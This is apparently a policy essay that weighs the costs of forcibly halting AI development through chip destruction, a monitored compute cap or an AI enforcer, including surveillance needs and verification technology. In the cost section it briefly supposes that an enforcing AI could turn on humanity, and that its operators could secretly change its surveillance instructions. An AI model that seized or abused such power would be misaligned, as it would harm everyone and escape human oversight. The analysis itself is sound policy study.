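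Closing every advanced factory would eliminate the entire supply of the most advanced chips instead of 62 percent of it, but would leave open the older factories that make most of the chips in cars and washing machines. The first difference raises the damage and the second lowers it, so about $6 trillion seems a reasonable figure for the first year. Later years would cost less as engineers redesigned products around older chips. People would also keep their phones for longer, which would be a minor inconvenience.

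### Costs in the three test cases

The table sets out the five items for each test case. The dollar figures are rough estimates for the first year.

| | Hardware destruction | Monitored cap | AI enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | About $800 billion | Some loss of value for clusters built to train the largest models | Almost none, unless the AI destroys rivals' chips |
| Other users | Small if factories can still make phone and computer chips, about $6 trillion if they close | Delay and expense for anyone who has to move chips to a monitored site | Almost none |
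| AI services | A few hundred billion dollars a year | Small, since existing models stay in use | Small |
| Financial losses | A sudden crash | A large fall in share prices, spread out if governments give notice | A fall for rival developers, perhaps with a gain for the operator |
| Benefits forgone | Nearly all progress that needs AI chips | Progress that needs training above the limit or banned research | Progress that only dangerous projects could bring |

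The cost of destroying hardware depends mainly on how the attacker prevents its replacement. If inspectors in each factory could block AI chips and let phone chips through, the largest item in the table would almost disappear. But inspectors need the cooperation of the factory's owner and government, which an attacker acting without consent is unlikely to get. Closing the factory is much more expensive because it stops the phone chips too.

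Under the monitored cap, companies could still sell the models they have already trained, and they would need chips to run them. Investors' losses would mostly be the profits they expected from models that the cap would stop anyone from training. Monitoring would add to the cost, but only by a small amount compared with a $6 trillion loss. Universities and small firms with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips or rent time elsewhere, which could be a serious burden for them even if the effect on world output were too small to notice.

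AI enforcement looks cheapest because it would interfere with the fewest activities. If a company operated it, the shareholders of rival companies would lose a great deal, but the operator could gain much of what they lost. The overall economic cost would then be small, even though one company would have an enormous advantage over all the others.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Over a long hold, the benefits forgone could outweigh everything else in the table. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, models how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In his simpler model, people run an advanced AI for as many years as they choose. Each year it raises consumption at a rate g and has a probability δ of killing everyone. They should stop when

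v(c) = g / δ,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts consumption at about $40,000 per person, so v starts at about 6. If the AI brings 10 percent growth with a 1 percent annual risk, g / δ is 10, and it is worth running until v has risen from 6 to 10. If the risk is 2 percent, g / δ is only 5, and people should never switch the AI on.

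How soon v reaches 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists express as a number, γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, and people should run the AI for 40 years. By then they would be 55 times richer, but would have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, there is a limit to how much consumption can improve life, and people should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 percent richer and would have run a 4 percent risk of extinction.

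Jones also considers a single decision to adopt AI, with one risk of extinction at the start. The highest acceptable risk is

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI),

where U is the total welfare that people can expect if they survive. If AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year and γ is 2, δ* is 4.9 percent. Even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7.1 percent, because people who already have nearly everything gain little from more. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years instead of 100, δ* jumps from 4.9 to 29 percent. Longer life doesn't lose its value in the way that extra consumption does, and Jones points out that it is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction.

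The loss from holding AI back therefore depends much more on medicine than on wealth. Someone who expects superintelligence mainly to make people richer should support a long delay even if the risk is fairly low, while someone who expects it to cure ageing could reasonably accept a high risk. This disagreement widens when Jones gives later years more weight. In the case of infinite consumption with γ at 2, δ* falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't lengthen life, and rises from 30 to 91 percent if it does.

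These percentages come from a choice between adopting AI now and never adopting it, whereas a pivotal act is meant to be temporary. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extends the model so that people can pause for safety research and the economy can grow without advanced AI. That growth weakens the case for accepting a high risk, because people who wait give up less.

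### Lives lost through delay

Bostrom makes the strongest case that delay is expensive. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a superintelligence that cured disease and ageing could save most of them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that with superintelligence they would die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds do, which gives them about 1,400 years. If the only alternative is never to build it, launching at once raises life expectancy as long as the chance x that everyone dies satisfies

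(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97 percent.

He then allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the annual death rate before the launch, 1/40, and let m₁ be the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. Let p₀ be the chance of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and let r be the rate at which research reduces it. The best time to launch is

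t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ],

or immediately if this is negative. Put another way, people should wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r). The table applies the formula to a few cases.

| Annual fall in risk from research | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk is 20% today | Wait if 50% | Wait if 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
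| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

Most of these delays are short compared with the decades that Scher and colleagues prepare for. The top row implies that if research reduces the risk by only 1 percent a year, people should launch immediately even at a 50 percent chance of extinction, because too many of them would die while waiting for the risk to fall.

The constant death rate of 1 in 40 is an important weakness, because it would mean about 205 million deaths a year in a world of 8.2 billion people, more than three times the number Bostrom gives. The average person may well have 40 years left, but most of the deaths come towards the end of that time, so the first years of a delay cost fewer lives than the formula implies. With the actual rate of 0.76 percent a year, the nine-year wait in the table becomes about 20 years. That is too long, because people alive today will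 die at a higher rate as they age. The right answer to Bostrom's question is probably between nine and 20 years.

His other main assumption is that only people who already exist count. He sets aside future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction and very little from a delay. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says that other important factors would affect the best date overall. A commenter objected that he should have put such decisive assumptions up front, and someone replied that they are in the title, which ends with "Mundane Considerations for Existing People". In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65, calls the paper's accelerationist position abhorrent in present circumstances.

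Several of Bostrom's refinements change the answer only moderately. Discounting future years of life by 3 percent a year lengthens the nine-year wait to about 11 years. Expecting a better life after the launch shortens it. So does giving extra weight to the worst-off, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait. A treatment for ageing that didn't need superintelligence would change the answer more, since people could then wait for decades.

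The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he favours developing it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. Hardware destruction and a low cap would stop development much earlier, when each year of delay may improve safety less. However, a dangerous system would already exist during his proposed pause. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause might cause a recession, or let hardware and algorithms improve so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends.

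### How much prevention is worth

In his later paper, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI for granted and works out the best level of spending on safety. If s is the share of income that people spend to reduce the risk, the best s satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V,

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, δ is the risk of extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, which makes V about 180. With cautious figures of 0.01 for η and 1 percent for δ, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent, so people should spend nearly 2 percent of their income on prevention.

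Jones's full model gives larger numbers. The main case assumes that there is a 1 percent risk of extinction in ten years' time, that money can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the death rate was around 0.3 percent. He also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs.

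The zeros occur when the risk is very low or when money does little to reduce it. If spending were a fifth as effective as in the main case, people should spend nothing. Jones assumes that every extra dollar removes a little more risk, but a chip ban that misses one large cluster may cost most of what a complete ban would and remove hardly any risk. His averages therefore don't show that a given pivotal act is worth its cost.

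His main results place no value on future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, can justify almost any sacrifice by people today. Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government can't base its policy on an argument that demands so much.

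### A break-even calculation

A simple way to test a proposed act is to divide its cost by the value of what it protects, which gives the smallest reduction in the risk of catastrophe that would justify it. Valuing an American life at $10 million makes it worth about 118 times American GDP per person. Applying the same ratio to the whole world, with annual output of about $110 trillion, values everyone alive at about $13,000 trillion, or $1.6 million each. Using $10 million for everyone would make the total six times larger and every act easier to justify.

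If hardware destruction closed the advanced factories and cost $6 trillion a year for ten years, the total would be $60 trillion, or 0.46 percent of $13,000 trillion. An act that was certain to work would then be worth its cost if it cut the risk of extinction by about half a percentage point. The cost estimate is deliberately high, since the annual loss should shrink over time.

But the act may fail or start a war. Let C be its cost and V the value of everyone alive. Let h be the chance that it holds, q the amount by which it raises the chance of war, and L the loss in such a war. If the act fails, it may also leave the world in more danger than before, for example because governments start secret AI projects in response. Let b be the rise in the risk of extinction in that case. If people pay the full cost whether or not the act holds, the fall in risk it must achieve when it does hold is

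R = [C + qL + (1 − h)bV] / (hV).

The table adds these complications one at a time.

| Assumptions | Fall in risk needed |
|---|---|
| The act costs $60 trillion and is certain to hold | 0.5 points |
| It has only a one-in-four chance of holding | 1.8 points |
| It also adds 10 points to the chance of a war that kills a tenth of humanity | 5.8 points |
| If it fails, it also raises the risk of extinction by 1 point | 8.8 points |

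A 10 percent chance of a war that costs $10.6 trillion in lost output, the Bloomberg Economics estimate, would add only about $1 trillion to the cost. But that estimate assumes that neither side uses nuclear weapons or strikes the other's homeland. A 10 percent chance of a war that kills a tenth of humanity would add $130 trillion, more than twice the cost of ten years without advanced chips.

If the act must lower the risk from AI by 8.8 percentage points to be worth its cost, the decision depends on how high that risk is to begin with. If the risk is above 90 percent, as MIRI's leadership believes, the act needs to remove only a tenth of it. If the risk is 10 percent, the act must remove nearly all of it. If the risk is 1 percent, as in Jones's main case, the act can't be worth its cost even if it works perfectly.

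The estimate must also include the benefits forgone. If the world economy would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year and better AI would add one more percentage point, ten years of delay would cost about $70 trillion in output. If AI would raise growth to 10 percent, the figure Jones uses, the loss would be about $700 trillion. To justify that loss alone, an act that was certain to hold would have to lower the risk from AI by 5.4 percentage points. The $700 trillion overstates the loss to people's welfare, since extra consumption is worth less to people who are already much richer. The growth also depends on AI not killing everyone, so someone who thinks it probably will should count only a small part of that sum.

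A monitored cap does better than hardware destruction on the same terms. Suppose the cap forgoes $70 trillion of growth over ten years, has direct costs of $100 billion a year, doesn't increase the risk of war and has a 50% chance of holding. If a failed cap also raises extinction risk by 1 percentage point, then to break even, the cap must lower that risk by about 2 points when it holds. Hardware destruction would need to lower it by 11 points if its costs included the same lost growth. Nearly half of that gap comes from the risk of war.

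For AI enforcement, the economic cost hardly affects whether the act is worthwhile. The test case assumes that the AI's makers have solved alignment, but they could be wrong. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 percent without the act, and there is a 10 percent chance that the enforcing AI turns on everyone. Even if the act cost nothing, to break even it would have to lower the extinction risk by about 9 percentage points when the AI stayed loyal.

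## Estimating how much surveillance enforcement needs

How much surveillance a pivotal act needs depends on how small a dangerous AI project can be. If such a project needs thousands of chips, inspectors can watch the large computing sites. If a few experts could manage with little equipment, inspectors would have to watch the experts. If anyone could do it on a home computer, they would have to watch everyone.

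### Watching large computing sites

Under the monitored cap that Scher and colleagues drafted, governments would have 120 days to find every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared facility. They would give the coalition's technical staff a register of the chips, with locations and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until an official certified their destruction. Inspectors would have continuous access to the sites and would monitor them with tamper-proof cameras and meters on the power, cooling and network.

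Training would get the closest attention. Anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP, which takes 16 H100s about a week, would first have to show inspectors the code and the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the run could use only techniques on an approved list. The draft bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, though officials could grant exceptions, for instance in medicine. The limit for further training of existing models is lower, at 10^23 FLOP, because people hold copies of many of them that nobody can take back.

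Most people would hardly notice any of this. A company would lose some of its trade secrets to inspectors from a rival country, and a university laboratory would need permission for experiments that it can now run freely. Inspections would also reduce privacy. Training data can contain medical records and private messages, which is why the draft requires inspectors' access to be logged and forbids them to take copies. To check that a data centre runs only permitted models, inspectors might also rerun a sample of its work, which could include people's conversations with a chatbot. There is precedent for placing inspectors in private buildings, since the American nuclear regulator keeps two in every commercial nuclear power plant.

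Outsiders can already see much of what happens at the largest sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, follows a data centre in Inner Mongolia using satellite images and public documents. Epoch's researchers saw workers clearing the land in October 2023. They later inferred from blurred cooling fans and parked cars in the images that buildings were running. They estimate that the site has computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips and 170 megawatts of electricity for its computers. They inferred the chip count from the type of chip, the cooling equipment and a reported figure for how full the racks are, so it could be quite inaccurate.

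That site is about 5,000 times larger than the biggest cluster the draft would leave unwatched. But satellite pictures can't show what the chips are computing, and at half speed the chips could pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in about three and a half hours. Inspectors can therefore use the pictures to decide where to go, but they still have to inspect the sites.

Small sites are much harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect real difficulty with sites below 100. Sixteen H100s use about as much electricity as 16 American homes, too little for a satellite to pick out. Smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, enough for at least 6,000 clusters of 16.

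To find clusters of this size, governments would go through sales records and electricity data, interview technicians, encourage whistleblowers and pose as buyers on the black market. Under the draft, they would also make reasonable efforts to monitor any sale of more than one H100-equivalent. So even the narrowest kind of surveillance would reach some people outside data centres.

### Watching researchers

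The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, allow training across scattered small clusters, or improve AI chips. Governments would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited work. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

Each country would have an agency that knows which researchers work close to what is banned and punishes those who break the ban. American and Chinese officials could interview people who once did restricted research or who work in neighbouring fields, and the interviewee's own government could supervise. Officials could also track where these people work and place auditors in organisations whose projects closely resemble banned research.

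The number of people affected depends on whom the agency decides to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to progress. About 70,000 people attend the leading conferences. Around a million work for the main hardware companies, and millions more have some basic technical knowledge of AI. If one official can hold 200 interviews a year, interviewing 5,000 people twice a year takes 50 officials, and interviewing 70,000 at the same rate takes 700, which is still a small staff compared with that of a tax office.

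The loss would be much more personal for researchers than for data centre owners. Researchers would give up a choice of subject, the freedom to publish, and some privacy about their careers and contacts, and they might go to prison for sharing an idea. American law already treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody produces it, even outside government. It is unclear whether this rule is constitutional, because the government dropped a 1979 case against a magazine, *The Progressive*, before the Supreme Court could decide. A gentler precedent is the international centre that paid former Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful work in the 1990s. AI researchers who lost their jobs under a ban might accept a similar offer.

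*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes several ways such monitoring could fail. Researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate. A state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may also keep them out of its classified research. Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft, sees one advantage for the inspectors, which is that so few people can advance the field that a government would struggle to recruit the best of them secretly. A small team with an unusual approach and ordinary computers would be harder to notice.

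Interviews also can't cover research that AI does by itself. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very demanding code on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Epoch AI interprets the increase as a sign that AI is helping. As AI does more of the research, an agency can learn less by asking people about their work and needs to know more about what the chips are doing.

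### Why the draft restricts research

Scher and colleagues dislike the idea of restricting research and explain it with simple arithmetic. The largest cluster that people can safely keep without inspection must shrink as fast as algorithms improve. If algorithms get r times more efficient each year, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents has to fall after t years to

16 / r^t.

With r at 3, the rate Scher and colleagues use, the limit falls to about 5 H100s after one year, 2 after two years and 0.6 after three. It drops below one H100 after two and a half years. A top gaming card does perhaps a fifth of an H100's work, so about four years of progress would make one gaming card as dangerous as the whole cluster is today.

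Inspectors would then have to monitor people's own computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is feasible and think it would be wrong even if it worked. They would rather restrict thousands of researchers than watch billions of computer users. The argument is strong for anyone who accepts the ban's aim, because without limits on research the mildest surveillance soon stops working.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. A similar discovery would lower a safe limit from 16 chips to about 2 with little warning. Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Governments can confiscate chips, but they can't make people forget a published method.

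The restrictions can allow some progress. Keeping the limit above one chip for ten years requires holding efficiency gains to about 32 percent a year, and keeping it there for 30 years requires holding them to at most 10 percent. Researchers now achieve a threefold improvement each year, a gain of 200 percent, so the restrictions would have to prevent most of that progress but could still work despite a few leaks.

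### How fast algorithms improve

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which used language models from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the study's finding that the required computing power halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3 to 1.8 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times, but adds little independent support because it also cites a 2024 study, apparently the same one.

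Newer estimates are mostly higher. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a rate of about 6× per year for modern models. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho's best guess is 10× per year, with an 80 percent chance that the rate is between 2× and 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16× to 60× per year for 2023 to 2025, depending on the averaging method, and forecasts about 20× for the following year.

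*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests a lower rate, about 2.2 times a year for training runs of 10^23 FLOP. It finds that many of the measured gains may come from using more computing power rather than from new ideas. Epoch AI reports that in the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds, someone with a small cluster gains less from a new algorithm than a large laboratory does.

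| Estimate | Annual fall in computing power needed | Safe limit after one year | Limit falls below one H100 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2 times | 7 | 3.5 years |
| Scher and colleagues | 3 times | 5 | 2.5 years |
| *From AGI to ASI* | 6 times | 2.7 | 19 months |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 times | 1.6 | 14 months |
| MIRI's forecast | 20 times | 0.8 | 11 months |
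| MIRI's highest figure | 60 times | 0.3 | 8 months |

MIRI's figures are probably too high for this purpose, because they measure catching up to an ability that another developer has already reached. Followers can save a lot of computing power by training a model on the output of a stronger one. Epoch AI mentions DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the stronger model's abilities with 3 percent of the computing power. If a cap came into force before anyone had built a catastrophic AI, a violator would have no such model to learn from. The lowest estimate has problems too, since it is extrapolated from experiments with at most 10^18 FLOP and leaves out better training data, which Ho thinks accounts for much of the progress.

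A rate between 3 and 10 times a year seems most likely, in which case the 16-chip limit would last between 14 months and two and a half years. Even at the lowest estimate in the table, it would last less than four years. The case for restricting research is therefore the same whichever estimate is right, but a faster rate would leave governments less time to set up the restrictions.

More chips can have a similar effect to better algorithms. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that both pause, with one six months behind the other. The world's computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a country that secretly restarts can move faster the longer it has waited. The country that is behind would need 12 months to reach the point where the leader stopped if it restarted immediately, but less than six months if it restarted after two years.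 Its rival would then have less time to react, so it must watch more closely to deter cheating.

In Gan's main example, deterrence becomes too expensive to be worthwhile for both countries after about 19 months. This takes 32 months if monitoring costs half as much, and the agreement doesn't work at all if monitoring costs twice as much. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why surveillance might have to grow even when everyone obeys the rules. Under the draft agreement, members could partly remedy this by limiting how many AI chips the factories make each year.

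### Watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines what a government might do if a technology let almost anyone destroy a city. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in every direction. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to a data centre, where AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the recording goes to an officer at a monitoring station, who can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors, which include most buildings. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them.

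Bostrom leaves open whether this system's benefits would outweigh its dangers. He does not recommend building it, and the name "freedom tag" is plainly ironic. Surveillance on this scale would become relevant to AI if algorithms improved until a home computer could train a catastrophic AI, or if somebody had already trained one. Barnett notes that a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a cluster of only a few, and that the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk. Once copies had spread, inspectors would have to watch every machine that could run them.

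Bostrom supposes that the Panopticon might cost $140 per person per year, and says that this would be "less than 1 per cent" of world GDP. In 2019, with 7.7 billion people, the total would have been $1.08 trillion. That was about 1.2 percent of world output at market exchange rates (roughly $88 trillion) and about 0.8 percent at purchasing-power rates ($135 trillion), which adjust for lower prices in poorer countries. With 8.2 billion people, the total would now be $1.15 trillion, or slightly over 1 percent of output at market rates and about 0.6 percent at purchasing-power rates.

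His claim is therefore correct by one measure and slightly wrong by the other. Purchasing-power rates make sense for the officers' wages but not for cameras and chips, which cost much the same everywhere. The burden would also be heavier than average in poor countries. In a country that produces $700 per person, the system would take a fifth of national output, so richer countries would have to pay for most of it.

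The $140 is an assumption, but a rough calculation suggests that it is possible. If factories kept up their earlier pace, the world had about 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, or one for every 155 people. If each chip costs $15,000 and lasts five years, one person's share costs about $19 a year. Nobody knows whether one chip could follow 155 live recordings well enough to recognise an illegal AI project. If it could, the Panopticon would need nearly every AI chip in existence.

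A much bigger problem is the number of innocent people the software would flag. Suppose that one person in a million is plotting something catastrophic, and that the software flags every plotter but also 0.1 percent of innocent people. Worldwide, it would flag about 8,200 plotters and 8.2 million innocent people, so each alarm would have only about a 0.1 percent chance of being real.

The burden also depends on how often the software makes a judgement. If it wrongly flags 0.1 percent of people every day, each person can expect a call from an officer about once every three years. If it wrongly flags 0.1 percent every waking hour, the calls come about every two months. Bostrom thinks that after terrorists had destroyed a few cities, the public would probably accept a hundred innocent people in prison for every real plotter. Reaching that ratio would require an error rate ten times lower. Even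 if the system caught 99 percent of plotters, 82 would remain free, and a single successful project could cause a catastrophe.

False alarms are much less of a problem when officials watch only people with the relevant skills. Suppose 70 of the 70,000 people at the leading AI conferences secretly do banned research. A test that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others would flag about 70 innocent people, one for each offender. The innocent people may still suffer badly, but investigators would have a reasonable chance of telling them apart from the guilty.

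### Measured harms

Bostrom expects several harms from universal surveillance. It could help despots survive rebellions, let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. He doesn't try to measure these effects, but economists and legal scholars have studied some of them.

The best evidence of long-term damage comes from East Germany, where the secret police, the Stasi, had about 190,000 informers by 1989, more than one for every hundred people. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compares otherwise similar neighbouring counties on opposite sides of the borders between Stasi districts. Some district offices recruited more informers per head than others. Years after reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted each other and public institutions less. Those counties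 also had lower incomes, higher unemployment and less self-employment.

The study can't fully separate the effect of surveillance from the effect of what the Stasi did with the information, such as ruining careers. The informers were also colleagues and friends, which gave people good reason to distrust each other. Cameras might not damage friendships in the same way. The draft's rewards for whistleblowers are closer to the East German case, because researchers would know that any colleague might report them.

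People also change their behaviour when nobody has threatened them. In June 2013, Edward Snowden revealed how much internet data the American National Security Agency was collecting. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tracked traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the news. Views fell by 20 to 30 percent, depending on the comparison, although reading the articles was legal. Marthews and Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, found a smaller effect on Google searches. An early version of their paper, which covered 282 search terms in 11 countries, found that searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the American government fell by about 2 percentage points.

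Neither study can rule out every other explanation for the change, but both suggest that surveillance discourages legal activities as well as illegal ones. Under a research ban, students might skip ordinary machine learning courses to avoid an interview with foreign officials. The draft lets officials redraw the boundary of restricted research as conditions change, which would make people even more cautious.

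AI surveillance can strengthen an autocracy without any informers. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined nearly 3 million Chinese government contracts with records of more than 9,000 incidents of unrest. After unrest, local governments bought more facial-recognition AI. *AI-tocracy* tested whether the technology worked by looking at days when the weather favoured protests, and found less unrest in places that had already bought more of it. Of the studies, this is the most relevant to a system like Bostrom's, because it concerns cameras and software rather than neighbours who inform on each other.

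### Leaving the watching to machines

Supporters of an AI agreement can reply that inspectors need to know very little about what chips are doing, and that machines could reveal only that much to them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device on every cable that carries information into or out of a data centre. The device computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal the data. An auditor can later choose some of the codes and ask the owner for the matching data, which goes to a sealed checking facility rather than to the auditor.

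In the system described in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), the facility then reruns the work to confirm that the owner described it honestly. Each side supplies computers that it trusts, and the two sets of results must match. The inspectors receive only a report in a format that both sides have agreed beforehand. They might learn, for instance, that a data centre was running an approved model, without seeing what anyone had asked it.

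This would remove most of the loss of privacy at large sites, but the technology is at an early stage. In 2026 the engineering company Amodo was building a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Participants in the *AViD Workshop 2026* thought developers could already prove which version of a model they were running. But *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes its method as a source of raw evidence, which somebody must still analyse to establish whether a data centre kept to the rules.

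Monitoring built into the chips is further away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) ranks 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most still require research and development. These include meters that count a chip's operations and switches that can turn it off. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that controls able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and say they know of no significant progress since that estimate was published. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, however, concludes that governments could verify many agreements without speculative advances, though some would need a large investment.

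If the machines aren't ready, or if rivals don't trust them, governments could give up privacy and let inspectors see everything the chips do. Or, as Barnett suggests as a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that no power reaches them. That would protect everyone's data, but it would also end the AI services the chips provide.

Even perfect monitoring devices would cover only declared sites, because a hidden cluster would not have one installed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, leaves out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, which inspectors would have to watch if algorithms kept improving. It also leaves out legal and sovereignty problems, so governments may still reject a method that the survey rates as feasible.

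Software can do some of the monitoring of researchers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that software could check that the code on monitored chips uses only known methods or has nothing to do with frontier AI, so no person would have to read it. But the code won't reveal what a researcher is planning or has told a colleague abroad, so enforcement would still need the interviews and whistleblowers.

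Bostrom suggests that a universal surveillance system should need permission from several independent parties to operate, and that each official should see only what a decision requires. These safeguards could prevent much casual abuse, but a later regime could still take control of the cameras, a danger he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

### What the three test cases would need

The monitored cap needs inspectors at large sites and limits on research from the start. Nobody else needs to be monitored as long as the research limits work. If they fail, the member governments must choose within a few years between giving up the cap and searching people's homes for computers. A government that joins should therefore ask how well the other members can enforce the research limits, because compliance with them is much harder to verify than the location of a large data centre.

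Destroying hardware would leave few AI chips to watch, but it could make surveillance harder in other ways. The attacker couldn't send inspectors or interview researchers in the countries it had attacked, so it would have to rely on spies and satellites, which are bad at finding small clusters. Researchers in those countries could keep improving their algorithms, and would have a strong reason to make them run on ordinary processors. The attacker would then have to watch more and more ordinary computers, without the AI chips that could have helped with the work.

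In AI enforcement, an AI would carry out the surveillance. It could start with large sites and well-known researchers, but it would have to find every dangerous project, however small. If algorithms improved enough for such a project to run on an ordinary computer, the AI would need access to ordinary computers everywhere. Its makers could instruct it to report only dangerous AI projects and delete all other data, which would protect privacy far better than officers in monitoring stations would. But outsiders could not easily check that it had deleted the data, and the operators could change its instructions without changing the surveillance equipment.

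## Judging how rivals and governments would respond to a unilateral act

A company or state that forcibly stops everyone else's AI development will meet resistance, and some of it may come years before the act. Rivals who hear of the plan can speed up, governments can seize the project, and states that lose their chips can rebuild in secret. Past attacks on nuclear programmes give some idea of how long force can delay a programme and what the targets do next.

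### Harm from the intention alone

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch argues that planning to shut down other projects by force does harm even if nobody carries out the plan. An organisation with such a plan would have to hire people who accept a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. These people would find it hard to work in good faith with other institutions, which would then be less willing to help. As the organisation grew, its members would also start to distrust each other, because a newcomer who questioned the plan might seem likely to betray it. If the team had a powerful AI, it would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves, and might act rashly.

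In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch also describes a risk to the employer. Developers who are willing to violate property laws and borders for the greater good might decide that their own chief executive is in the way, and leave with a copy of the AI.

Other laboratories would learn of the plan when staff changed jobs. They would see that the winner was going to control the future and impose its own theory of alignment. They might also fear being hurt if an attack on their hardware went wrong. Critch expects this fear to make them desperate to "get there first" with a pivotal act of their own, and to lead them to take more risks on the way.

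He offers no measurements to support these predictions, and some are easier to believe than others. Armies and intelligence agencies recruit people for hostile work without falling apart, so hiring is probably a bigger problem for a company than for a state. The fear is harder to avoid, because a team that kept its plan secret would also prevent outsiders from checking whether the plan was sane.

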